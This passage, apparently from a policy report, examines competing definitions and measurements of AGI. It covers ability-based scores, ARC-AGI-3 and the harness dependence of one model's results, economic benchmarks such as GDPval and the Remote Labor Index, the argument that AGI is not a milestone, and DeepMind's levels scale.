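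Other people may still act on an announcement of AGI. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* observed in 2025 that such an announcement could have large effects in the financial markets, and that an investor who hears "AGI" may not realise the speaker means something spiritual. Altman had already called the term "hugely overloaded". A company that uses it in public could reduce the confusion by stating what it has and has not measured.

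Congress told the Steering Committee to include "measurable goals" in its strategy, to support decisions about resources and budgets, but did not define AGI. The committee can discuss AGI for a year without defining it, but will have to supply a definition if it recommends in its report that money be released once a system reaches AGI.

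## Defining AGI by mental abilities or by learning new tasks

Brockman welcomed the "AGI era" without naming a test, but researchers have proposed definitions that at least produce a number. One group of researchers scores an AI system on the mental abilities that psychologists measure in people. Another measures how efficiently a system learns tasks that are new to it.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI by mental abilities, as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of their abilities. The definition leaves out physical skills. It also leaves out economic value, because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent. The paper's 33 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, and the psychologist Kevin McGrew,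 who helped develop the psychological theory behind the definition.

That theory is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. It rests on more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. It arranges mental abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow it, explicitly or implicitly.

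### Ten abilities, ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues score systems on ten broad abilities, each worth 10 per cent of the total. They divide each ability into narrower ones with their own weights. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has four points for induction, two each for deduction and theory of mind (working out what other people know or believe), and one each for planning and adaptation. A system that can do all the tasks scores 100 per cent, which counts as AGI. The published scores, each out of ten, are uneven.

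| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From spelling to long documents | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Problems that habit cannot solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
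| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling fluently, without inventing | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple things quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Of the 30 points that separate the two models, 13 came from mathematics and reasoning and ten from images and sound, where GPT-4 had scored nothing. Neither kind of long-term memory improved. The memory storage tasks include summarising the ending of a novel draft that the user showed the system the day before, which most adults would find easy. Speed did not improve either, as both models earned three points for reading, writing and calculating quickly and none for the other seven speed tests, such as reaction time and moving a pointer.

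Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately made the framework a list of tasks with examples rather than a fixed exam. Anyone may grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. A good result on a particular dataset is usually necessary for credit but not sufficient. This makes it harder for a developer to earn a high score by training on the questions. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that two honest graders can also arrive at different totals as a result.

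Nobody appears to have published a total score for a 2026 model. In August 2026 the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57 per cent describes a model from the previous summer and does not indicate what Astra would score. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) expected ordinary engineering to close most of the remaining gaps and thought only memory storage needed a breakthrough. Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, gave a 50 per cent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 per cent by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on the essay, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident, but he gave no new scores.

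### What the total hides

A system that scored 90 per cent on each of the ten abilities would have the same total as one that scored perfectly on nine and could not store new memories. An employer could train the first system in the company's procedures but would have to explain them to the second every day. Hendrycks and colleagues give almost the same example, warn that the total "could be misleading" and recommend publishing the full profile of scores.

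Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights and asks whether a system that keeps nothing from one session to the next can be called generally intelligent. Changing the weights has a modest effect on the total score. If memory storage counted for 20 per cent and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's total would fall from 57 to about 51. If mathematics got the 20 per cent instead, it would rise to about 62. GPT-5 would not qualify as AGI under any weighting that gives every ability a fair share.

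Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, blames the average itself, because it lets a strength make up for a weakness elsewhere. He replaces it with a family of averages:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten ability scores, and p sets how much high scores can make up for low ones. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the scores' product. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. Fourati averages the results from p = −1 to p = 1. Using an earlier total of 58 for GPT-5, he gets 24 for that model and 7 for GPT-4.

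A geometric mean is zero if any of the scores is zero, so GPT-5's should be zero. Fourati reports 16 because he replaces each zero with one millionth to avoid this result. Replacing it with one thousandth would double the 16, although GPT-5's memory would be no better. The 24 is partly arbitrary for the same reason. Fourati supports it by citing GPT-5's scores of about 10 to 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, which are closer to 24 than to 58. But the two percentages measure different things, and they could be close by accident.

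His underlying point is sound. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from zero to three out of ten, the ordinary average would rise only from 57 to 60, while the geometric mean would rise from zero to about 54. A drafter can get most of the benefit without the geometric mean by requiring a minimum score in every ability. Even a pass mark on the ordinary average helps if it is high enough, because with ten equally weighted abilities, a system that scores zero in any of them cannot score above 90 per cent overall.

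### Measuring how a system learns

A system can also score highly on familiar tasks because its developer trained it on many similar ones. For this reason, AI researcher François Chollet argued in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* that a measure of intelligence should look at how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the foundation, accordingly reserves the term AGI for a system that could learn everything people can, at least as efficiently as they do.

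ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, consists of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The games require no language or specialist knowledge, only basic ideas that the designers assume everyone has. The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people, so a system that tries every move until something works scores lower than one that understands the rules.

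ARC Prize set the human standard by testing about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. This excludes people who gave up, so the standard is stricter than the phrase "human baseline" suggests. ARC Prize states that humans can solve all the environments, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game logs that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent. Both can be true, since different people may have solved different games. Anyone writing a contract that requires "human-level" performance on ARC-AGI-3 would have to specify which figure applies.

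### Astra's two scores

The same model, Astra, scored both 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent on the same semi-private set of ARC-AGI-3 games, which developers cannot study in advance. ARC Prize ran it with two harnesses and several settings for how much it should reason before acting.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
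| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with reasoning switched off in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness.

The difference is in what the model retains between moves. In the standard harness, it keeps only the notes it writes down. The adapter also keeps its hidden reasoning and condenses a long history into a summary. OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July, when its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent. According to OpenAI, the harness discarded the model's hidden reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time, and it dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Changing those two settings raised Sol's score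 on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but its complaint seems fair. The human testers could remember their earlier moves, and OpenAI's own products use the settings the company wanted. ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the standard harness too, because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface and allows a direct comparison. ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It now publishes both results with labels.

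Labels help only if people read them. The comparison that spread after Astra's launch set its 99.9 per cent against Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW admits that its launch coverage made the same mistake. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 per cent for Sol to 62.7 per cent for Astra, which is still a very large improvement in less than two months.

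With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. Whether that makes it as efficient as a person depends on the measure. ARC Prize chose to count actions because they show how much experience a player needed, but a company choosing between an AI system and a human employee would probably compare costs. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, while Astra's runs through the whole set cost between roughly $17,000 and $50,000.

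Even so, ARC Prize does not treat a full score as proof of AGI, because the test has a narrow format and its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems outside a game. ARC Prize says its series of tests is meant to measure the remaining gap between current AI and AGI. On that view, a low score is evidence that a system is not AGI, but a full score shows only that the test can no longer measure the gap. ARC Prize then builds a harder test. This policy makes sense for research, but it does not give organisations a score at which they can conclude that AGI has arrived.

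### Human tests in machines

If two people get the same score on a good memory test, psychologists have grounds to conclude that their memories are about equally good. To conclude the same about a person and a machine, they need evidence that the test relates to memory in the same way in machines as in people, which they call measurement invariance. Aguilera Briones, who rated this family of definitions highly for testability, warns that standard procedures make a score reproducible but do not show that it measures the same ability in an artificial system.

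The ten abilities may not describe machines well, because psychologists found them by studying how test scores vary among people, and machines may have different strengths and weaknesses. Khoja and Hiscott give the example of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete patterns of shapes. The best AI models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the problems as text descriptions instead of pictures, so a low score on the pictures may reflect poor vision more than poor reasoning. Chollet's approach has the same problem. When an engineer enlarged some ARC-AGI puzzles without changing their logic, the models did much worse, although a person would hardly have noticed the difference.

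Hendrycks and colleagues reply in part by testing many narrow abilities separately, so that strength in one cannot easily mask weakness in another. They use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds in which a model uses a strength to make up for a weakness. For instance, a model that cannot store anything permanently can keep a huge amount of text in working memory instead, but this becomes expensive to run and fails over days or weeks. They also advise graders to rephrase questions in case a developer has trained a model on them. These precautions would catch a model that had memorised the answers, but they would not show whether a model that passes without doing so is using the ability that the test measures in people.

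The two approaches also treat workarounds differently. Hendrycks and colleagues give no credit for long-term memory to a system that only rereads its notes, while ARC Prize reports what Astra can do with its provider's memory features and labels the result as such. Astra's 99.9 per cent therefore does not show that it has the long-term memory on which GPT-5 scored zero. Remembering its reasoning during a game is closer to working memory than to learning something and using it weeks later.

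Whether the doubt matters depends on how someone uses the score. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) distinguishes several uses that need different evidence. A score that only describes how a system did on certain tasks needs correct sampling and arithmetic. A score used to measure an ability needs evidence that the test covers that ability and that the system arrives at its answers in the expected way. A score used to predict results elsewhere has to work on new cases of the kind it is meant to predict, but this doesn't require proof that the ten abilities exist in machines. Comparing models from different families requires further evidence. The paper cites a 2026 study by Jung and colleagues, in which tests that were moderately reliable under changes to the questions and prompts still ranked the systems in the wrong order.

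### Choices about what counts

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart trace disagreements about intelligence to conflicts between political, social and ethical values. Readers can check that claim against the ten abilities, because the weights are public. Theory of mind is worth two points, the same as calculus, while speed is worth ten. Someone who thought of intelligence mainly as getting on with other people, or as manual skill, would have divided the points differently. The sample questions are in English, and several assume an American education, such as one about the goals of the US civil rights movement.

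Hendrycks and colleagues can answer that the abilities come from a century of data rather than their own preferences. They add that social skills appear in several places, including common sense and the recognition of emotions in faces. Aguilera Briones accepts that the theory originated independently, but notes that its adaptation to machines, the weights and the choice of certifier did not, and asks for these choices to be disclosed. Factor analysis also sorts only the tests that psychologists thought worth giving. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves acknowledge that their tests are not culturally neutral and that equal weighting is one option among many.

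ARC-AGI-3 avoids some of these choices by leaving out language and learned culture, but it still favours one kind of intelligence, the ability to work out abstract rules in few moves, over many other admirable kinds. So the critique applies to both definitions, and it is strongest when a government adopts one of them as a neutral measure for everyone.

### General with respect to what?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, raises a more mathematical objection. He argues that a claim like "this system is generally intelligent" has no definite meaning until one specifies the family of tasks, how often each task comes up, how to score performance, and what resources the system may use. He writes the claim as AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), where A is the system and the other four letters stand for those choices. His argument depends mainly on μ, the task distribution. A system that always succeeds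 on written tasks and always fails on visual ones scores 90 per cent if nine tasks in ten are written and 50 per cent if half are. No further fact determines which figure measures its real generality.

This defeats only definitions that leave the task distribution unstated, and Majumdar concludes that the sweeping claims are undefined, not false. The framework by Hendrycks and colleagues holds up fairly well because its weighted list of tasks amounts to a rough distribution, although it leaves the exact questions and most resource limits open. ARC-AGI-3's scores also hold up, because it has a fixed set of games, a scoring rule and labelled harnesses. ARC Prize's wider definition of AGI does not hold up in its present form, since nobody has listed all the skills people can learn or said how much each one counts.

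Majumdar also reports that arbitrarily small changes in the task distribution can stop a system from qualifying as AGI. This danger is limited when the score is a plain average. If 1 per cent of the tasks change, an average on a scale of 0 to 100 can move by at most one point, so a system that passed by five points would still pass. The margin protects less when every task changes slightly, as the enlarged puzzles show. Parties to a contract can set the pass mark slightly higher than they need and require the test to be repeated with altered questions.

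His last result is that no computer program can certify AGI without error in every possible case, whether it is examining another system or itself. The argument resembles older proofs that no program can check every other program for a given kind of behaviour. Companies still test and buy software despite those proofs. Similarly, a certifier of AGI only has to judge a few actual systems, and can accept a known risk of error. But the result is a reason to distrust any system's certification of itself.

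### What an organisation could decide

Suppose that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to end their licence when a model reached 95 per cent on the Hendrycks score. Its ten abilities, weights and many sample tasks would have given them a much better starting point than the wording of OpenAI's charter. They would still have needed to choose the exact tests, the harness, the graders and the procedure for replacing tests that were no longer useful. They would also have needed to clarify the comparison with a "well-educated adult", because Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100 per cent represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, and many people with degrees presumably have not.

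The profile is more useful than the total to a company that wants to know what a system lacks. If a job requires learning a client's preferences over several months, a zero for memory storage is a good reason to ask the seller how the product retains information. A high score is weaker evidence that the system can do the job. According to the paper, the score does not directly predict automation, so the company would still need to test the system on its own work.

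A research funder can use ARC-AGI-3 results to compare how well systems learn in unfamiliar settings, provided it uses the same harness for all of them. A buyer who plans to use OpenAI's memory features would learn more from the adapter result. For a planning office, the speed of the change may matter more than either figure. If a committee had considered Sol's 7.8 per cent in July, the result would have been out of date by its September meeting.

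Neither score is suitable for deciding when a developer should add safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues use terms other than AGI for systems that could engineer a pandemic or carry out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and they note that some strategically important kinds of AI could arrive before AGI. A model that scores zero on long-term memory might still be one of these systems.

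## Defining AGI by work and economic effect

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left economic value out of their definition, whereas OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". An employer or a finance ministry might well prefer this definition to a memory test, because they are interested in what work a system can do. But it is difficult to check whether a system meets the description.

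OpenAI may itself one day have to estimate how close a rival is to AGI, a threshold it has never specified. Its charter promises that if another project with good values and a concern for safety comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI has also changed its wording. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the phrase "generally smarter than humans", which does not mention work. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that Sam Altman published in April 2026 give AGI less weight than the charter did.

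### What the charter's words leave open

"Most" could mean most tasks, most working hours or most wages, and the Remote Labor Index shows how much these can differ. The index is a test of 240 projects that clients once paid freelancers to do. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts their total value at more than $140,000 and their total length at over 6,000 hours. Scale AI, which helped to create the test, gives a median price of $200 and a median length of about 11.5 hours. The cheaper half of the projects was therefore worth at most $24,000 in total. A system that could do only those 120 projects would do half the work by count but at best about a sixth by value. The shorter half of the projects likewise accounts for less than a quarter of the hours.

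Counting jobs instead of tasks changes the answer again. A system that could do four-fifths of the tasks in every occupation could do most of the work, yet might be unable to hold any job. Ethan Mollick, a business professor, avoids this problem by defining AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in his newsletter One Useful Thing, he concedes that this leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. By his definition, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" AGI. OpenAI's definition does not limit "work" to computer tasks, so a strict reader could require a system to do nursing and plumbing as well. It is also unclear whether "economically valuable" covers unpaid work, such as looking after your own children.

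The charter gives no date for the jobs it covers. In 1800 most people worked the land, and machines that nobody would call AGI now do most of what they did. Fairly ordinary technology might therefore outperform people at most jobs on a list fixed at some date. If the list is instead updated as the economy changes, AI could improve for decades without ever outperforming people at most of the jobs on it. When machines do a job cheaply, its price drops and people move to work that machines can't yet do, which then makes up more of what is economically valuable. The freelance market that supplied the index's projects is already changing. In *Work at the Frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI and the freelance platform Upwork report shifting demand, new combinations of skills and larger budgets for AI-related projects.

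"Highly autonomous" leaves open how much supervision a system may have. For example, language models drafted most of *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US research organisation RAND. The researchers supplied outlines, went through dozens of rounds of revision and checked every reference, because the models sometimes cited papers that did not exist. The models did most of the work if it is measured in pages, but they could not have delivered the report alone or replaced any of the researchers.

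Finally, "outperform" could refer to quality, speed or price. Someone hiring a translator usually cares about all three and will trade one against another. The charter sets no limit on cost, so a system that did everyone's job slightly better but cost ten times their wages would qualify as AGI.

### Able, cheaper, adopted

People who say that AI "can do" a kind of work may mean that a system can do it to the required standard, that it does the work more cheaply than a person, including the cost of computing, failed attempts and checking, or that firms have actually handed the work over. Taken literally, the charter makes only the first claim. The $100 billion profit test that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on was closer to the third, since profits on that scale would require a great many paying customers. Aguilera Briones also asks for evidence that firms have handed work over before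 applying an economic definition.

The first claim can be true while the second is false. When the index's organisers tested new models in July 2026, they allowed Claude Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project and Claude Opus 4.8, a cheaper Anthropic model, up to $50. Fable 5 produced acceptable work on 15.8 per cent of projects and Opus 4.8 on 8.3 per cent. If every run had used its full allowance, each acceptable project would have cost about $950 with Fable 5 and $600 with Opus 4.8. The original clients paid about $600 per project on average, and half of them paid $200 or less. The models' actual computing costs were lower, because the organisers set limits that they expected most runs to stay under. But these estimates leave out the wages of the people who would have to check the work, and only about one in six of Fable 5's deliverables was acceptable.

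For other work, cost is hardly an obstacle. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, describes models doing certain professional tasks about 100 times faster than human experts and at a fraction of the cost. The savings in time and money would be smaller than this comparison suggests if a person then had to spend an hour checking a result that the model produced in four minutes.

Adoption doesn't prove that a system is better. Many companies replaced receptionists with recorded menus, though few callers would say the menus did the job better. Firms may accept worse work if it is cheap enough, and may ignore better work because of regulation, habit or an existing contract. An organisation that judged ability by market share could therefore overestimate or underestimate what a system can do.

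### GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval tests economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations in which people do much of their work digitally, chosen from the nine industries that contribute most to US economic output (Brand and Burnham, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, 2026). Experts devised 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote for a prospective client, and in another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm writes up an insurance claim. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average.

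Experts then compare the AI's output with a professional's and choose the one they prefer, or call it a tie. In February 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had the best score, 74 per cent, winning 60 per cent of the comparisons and tying 14 per cent. The ordinary GPT-5.2, at a high reasoning setting, won 50 per cent and tied 21 per cent.

The interpretation of that second result depends on whether "outperform" includes ties. GPT-5.2 won on exactly half the tasks, which is not most of them, but it won or tied on 71 per cent. The charter's wording favours counting only wins. Brand and Burnham prefer to include ties because some tasks leave little room to improve on the human version; two correct price quotes, for example, ought to tie. Even a perfect score would not by itself satisfy the charter, because it would cover only digital tasks in 44 occupations.

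Astra's launch materials included no GDPval score. The nearest substitute is GDPval-AA, a test that Artificial Analysis (2026) adapted from the GDPval tasks. It compares models directly and rates them in Elo points, as in chess. Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which under the usual chess formula means it would win about 44 per cent of comparisons between the two. This may be partly because Astra worked in fewer steps, 24 per task against Sol's 45. Astra can't simply be worse at office work, since it gained about 90 points on Artificial Analysis's test of projects lasting several weeks.

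Neither result shows whether Astra outperforms people. In the version of GDPval-AA that Brand and Burnham examined, an AI judge compared the models only with one another. Checking Brockman's "AGI era" against OpenAI's own definition would require the original test, which compares models' work with people's.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation that warns about risks from AI, created the Remote Labor Index with Scale AI. The index's projects come from 23 fields of freelance work, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Each project consists of the client's brief, the input files and the work the freelancer delivered. An AI system receives the brief and the input files and has to produce the finished work.

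Human evaluators then decide whether a reasonable client would consider the result at least as good as the freelancer's. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a client who wanted a new version of an engagement ring, with a differently cut stone, as a 3D model and as realistic images in two colours of gold. Fable 5 did much better than earlier models, but its setting for the stone was so crude that a client would not have accepted the work. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered a malformed 3D model and a good-looking picture made with an image generator.

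The best system scored 2.5 per cent at the launch in October 2025. *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, gives the ranking of 10 November 2026, with Fable 5.2 at 41.3 per cent, Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3 and Astra at 20.8. Two months after OpenAI welcomed the AGI era with Astra, evaluators still preferred the freelancer's work to Astra's in about four projects out of five. Even Fable 5.2 fell short of "most". The Center for AI Safety says that the best score is doubling every three months. The score can double only once more, to about 83 per cent, because it cannot exceed 100 per cent.

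Some of the rise from 2.5 to 15.8 per cent comes from better test conditions rather than better models. In the first round, the systems had an hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and, where the job required it, a powerful graphics processor. The organisers also added a second AI agent that criticised the first one's work and sent it back for revision. These changes are fair, since a freelancer has software and more than an hour.

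The July figure also changed slightly after publication, from the 16.1 per cent reported in *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) to 15.8 per cent. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 of the 240 projects. The later figure would be consistent with a complete count. If a contract had set its trigger at 16 per cent, the condition would have been met and then no longer met within weeks.

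The organisers' experience with an AI judge is a caution for anyone hoping to save money on evaluators. They adjusted the judge until it agreed with people about earlier models, then had it judge two new ones.

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it could still help a researcher track progress, but it could not certify that a system had reached a particular level. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to notice that the bathroom picture is fake. Operating professional software is one of the things today's AI systems do worst, and this weakness affected both the work and the judging.

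### Why one model can score 71 per cent and 2.5 per cent

GPT-5.2 took both tests, with very different results.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the tasks | Devised by experts | Past freelance projects |
| Usual output | Text, office documents | 3D models, video, audio, designs |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Standard for success | Win or tie with a professional | At least as good as the freelancer |
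| Score of GPT-5.2 | 71% | 2.5% |

The standards for success are nearly the same, so they can't explain much of the difference. The kind of output probably explains more. Current models handle text better than images and sound, and the index is weighted towards visual and audio work because its organisers chose projects whose results an evaluator could look at or listen to. A project with many files that have to fit together, such as a building design, also gives a system more chances to make an error that spoils the whole project. Test conditions mattered too, because some projects call for professional programs that don't run on the testers' operating system, so the models had to use weaker substitutes.

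A third test suggests that task length can't fully explain the gap in scores. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, contains tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law that take an expert two hours on average, yet the best score in February was 30 per cent, compared with 74 on GDPval. The tasks come with a realistic clutter of irrelevant files, Mercor revised them to make them harder for AI models, and an AI checks the answers against a list of required facts. Brand and Burnham could not tell how much these features made the tasks differ from ordinary work.

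An organisation that read only one of the two tests in early 2026 could have misread GDPval as evidence that AI was about to take over office work, or the Remote Labor Index as a reason to ignore AI for another year. Brand and Burnham point out that GDPval leaves out much of economic output, and the index much of remote labour. In both tests, the system also receives a clear brief with everything it needs and delivers a single result, so it never has to ask what the client meant or respond when the client changes their mind. Brand and Burnham therefore expect AI systems that score highly to change jobs before eliminating them, as people spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it.

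Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has tried the more direct method of giving models its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that six models attempted real tasks from the institute and none met the standard it expects of an employee. They included Fable 5.2 and a newer version of Astra, which lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. The tasks closely represent the work Epoch would delegate, though not the wider economy. A bank or a law firm could test models on its own work in the same way.

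### From more output to more value

Even work that passes such a test may add little value, because someone still has to want it. Suppose a software company's programmers start using AI and write twice as much code, but the company releases only a fifth more software and customers download no more of it. Reviewing, testing and deciding what to build may still take as long as before, delaying the release of the extra code. The new releases may also be better in ways that downloads don't measure. Either way, the amount of code would be a poor measure of what the company had gained.

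Mollick's trial of Fable 5.2 has the same gap. He asked the model to start a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas, chose a news service for people who sell equipment to parks and water authorities, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. This is an impressive amount of competent work, but it will earn $20,000 only if enough sales representatives subscribe, and none have so far.

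### The argument that AGI is not a milestone

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think these gaps make searching for a threshold pointless. In their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, they argue that a technology affects the economy when people use it, and that adoption is slow. Companies have to build products around it, reorganise their work, train their staff and satisfy regulators. Better models don't remove the need for any of this. So even if every expert agreed that a system was AGI, very little would change immediately, and businesses and governments could not use that agreement to decide what to do.

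OpenAI partly agrees with this, and predicts in its charter that AI will have a broad impact on society before AGI arrives. If the effects begin before the threshold and continue for decades after it, the date of the threshold is not very informative.

The argument depends on how slow adoption is, and its best historical support is electricity. Sarma and colleagues, citing Narayanan and Kapoor among others, report that productivity gains across US manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power, but they doubt that AI will take as long. Software reaches customers over the internet almost at once, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. A sufficiently capable system might also help to install itself, for instance by rewriting a company's old software so that it could take over the work. Narayanan and Kapoor have a fair answer to the ChatGPT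 figure, because a person can open an account in a minute without changing how their employer operates. Their answer is weaker on the possibility that AI will do part of the reorganising, since no earlier technology could.

Their conclusion holds up well for decisions about employment. A labour ministry deciding when to expand unemployment support needs to know who is losing work, and it can't learn that from a test of what AI can do. Such a test is similarly inadequate for an investor estimating next year's revenue or a company deciding how many people to hire. Sarma and colleagues also think labour and education policy can follow observed economic effects.

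Organisations that wait for economic effects may find it hard to tell whether AI caused them. Welingelichte Kringen reports that the Netherlands has 1.2 million self-employed people without staff, 62,000 fewer than a year earlier, mainly because of stricter checks on employers who passed off their staff as self-employed. Among young people in creative and language occupations, the number of self-employed fell from 13,000 to 11,000, and the Dutch statistics office does not say whether AI played a part. A trigger based on economic effect would need a way to separate AI's effect from other causes, and people would already have been out of work for some time before statisticians agreed on one.

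### When waiting for adoption is too late

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that some decisions depend on what AI makes possible, whether or not many people use it. Security is the clearest case. A system that could help an attacker break into a hospital's network would be dangerous even if only one attacker used it, and the hospital would need its defences ready before the first attempt. Slow adoption of AI in other fields, such as accounting, would not reduce that danger. Sarma and colleagues point out that a new capability probably exists first inside the company that developed it, and they conclude that safety and security measures should be based on capability. A developer's decision about how well to guard its model against theft matters most before anyone has adopted the model.

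The reply also covers preparations that take a long time. When planners need to start depends on how the preparation time compares with the delay between a capability and its effects. If retraining a workforce takes four years and the effects take twenty to arrive, a ministry can wait until the capability exists, or even until the first effects appear. If the effects take only two years, a ministry that waits for the capability will finish two years late, so it would have to start on the basis of a forecast. A capability threshold is therefore a useful signal for planners only when the delay is at least as long as the preparation and waiting for the effects themselves would leave too little time. In RAND's 2024 planning exercises, participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they believed they had.

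Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of this reply and still deny that AGI is a milestone. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, Sarma and colleagues expect that dangerous capabilities may come before AGI. A hospital needs to know whether AI can break into networks, and a developer needs to know what a thief could do with its model, but neither needs to know whether the same system could also redesign a bathroom.

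## Scales that grade AI systems by level

Narayanan and Kapoor object to treating AGI as a single milestone that an organisation could wait for. A scale with several levels partly avoids this objection, because people can use it to describe how far a system has come without deciding whether the system is AGI. The best-known scale comes from Google DeepMind's *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). It grades how well a system performs and, separately, how wide a range of tasks it can handle. It is based on the scale of driving automation that carmakers and regulators use for self-driving cars.

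### Performance and generality

From Level 2 upwards, the scale compares a system with adults who already have the skill in question.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator | People doing online piecework |
| 1: Emerging | At least equal to an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
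| 3: Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4: Exceptional | 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None |

Comparing systems with skilled adults solves the problem of the Portuguese contracts, since a translation system would have to match people who can read Portuguese. But the standard can still be lower than its name suggests. An "Expert" system for writing in English writes better than nine in ten literate, fluent adults. Many of those adults rarely write anything longer than an email, so a newspaper editor might well reject the system's work.

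The grid has only two columns for generality, narrow and general. "General" means a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues judged that, as of September 2023, language models such as ChatGPT were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. They therefore placed ChatGPT in the general column at Level 1, "Emerging AGI". They also placed the best language models in the narrow column at Level 2, for the few tasks they did well. Two companies could therefore have read the grid correctly and still given the same model different levels.

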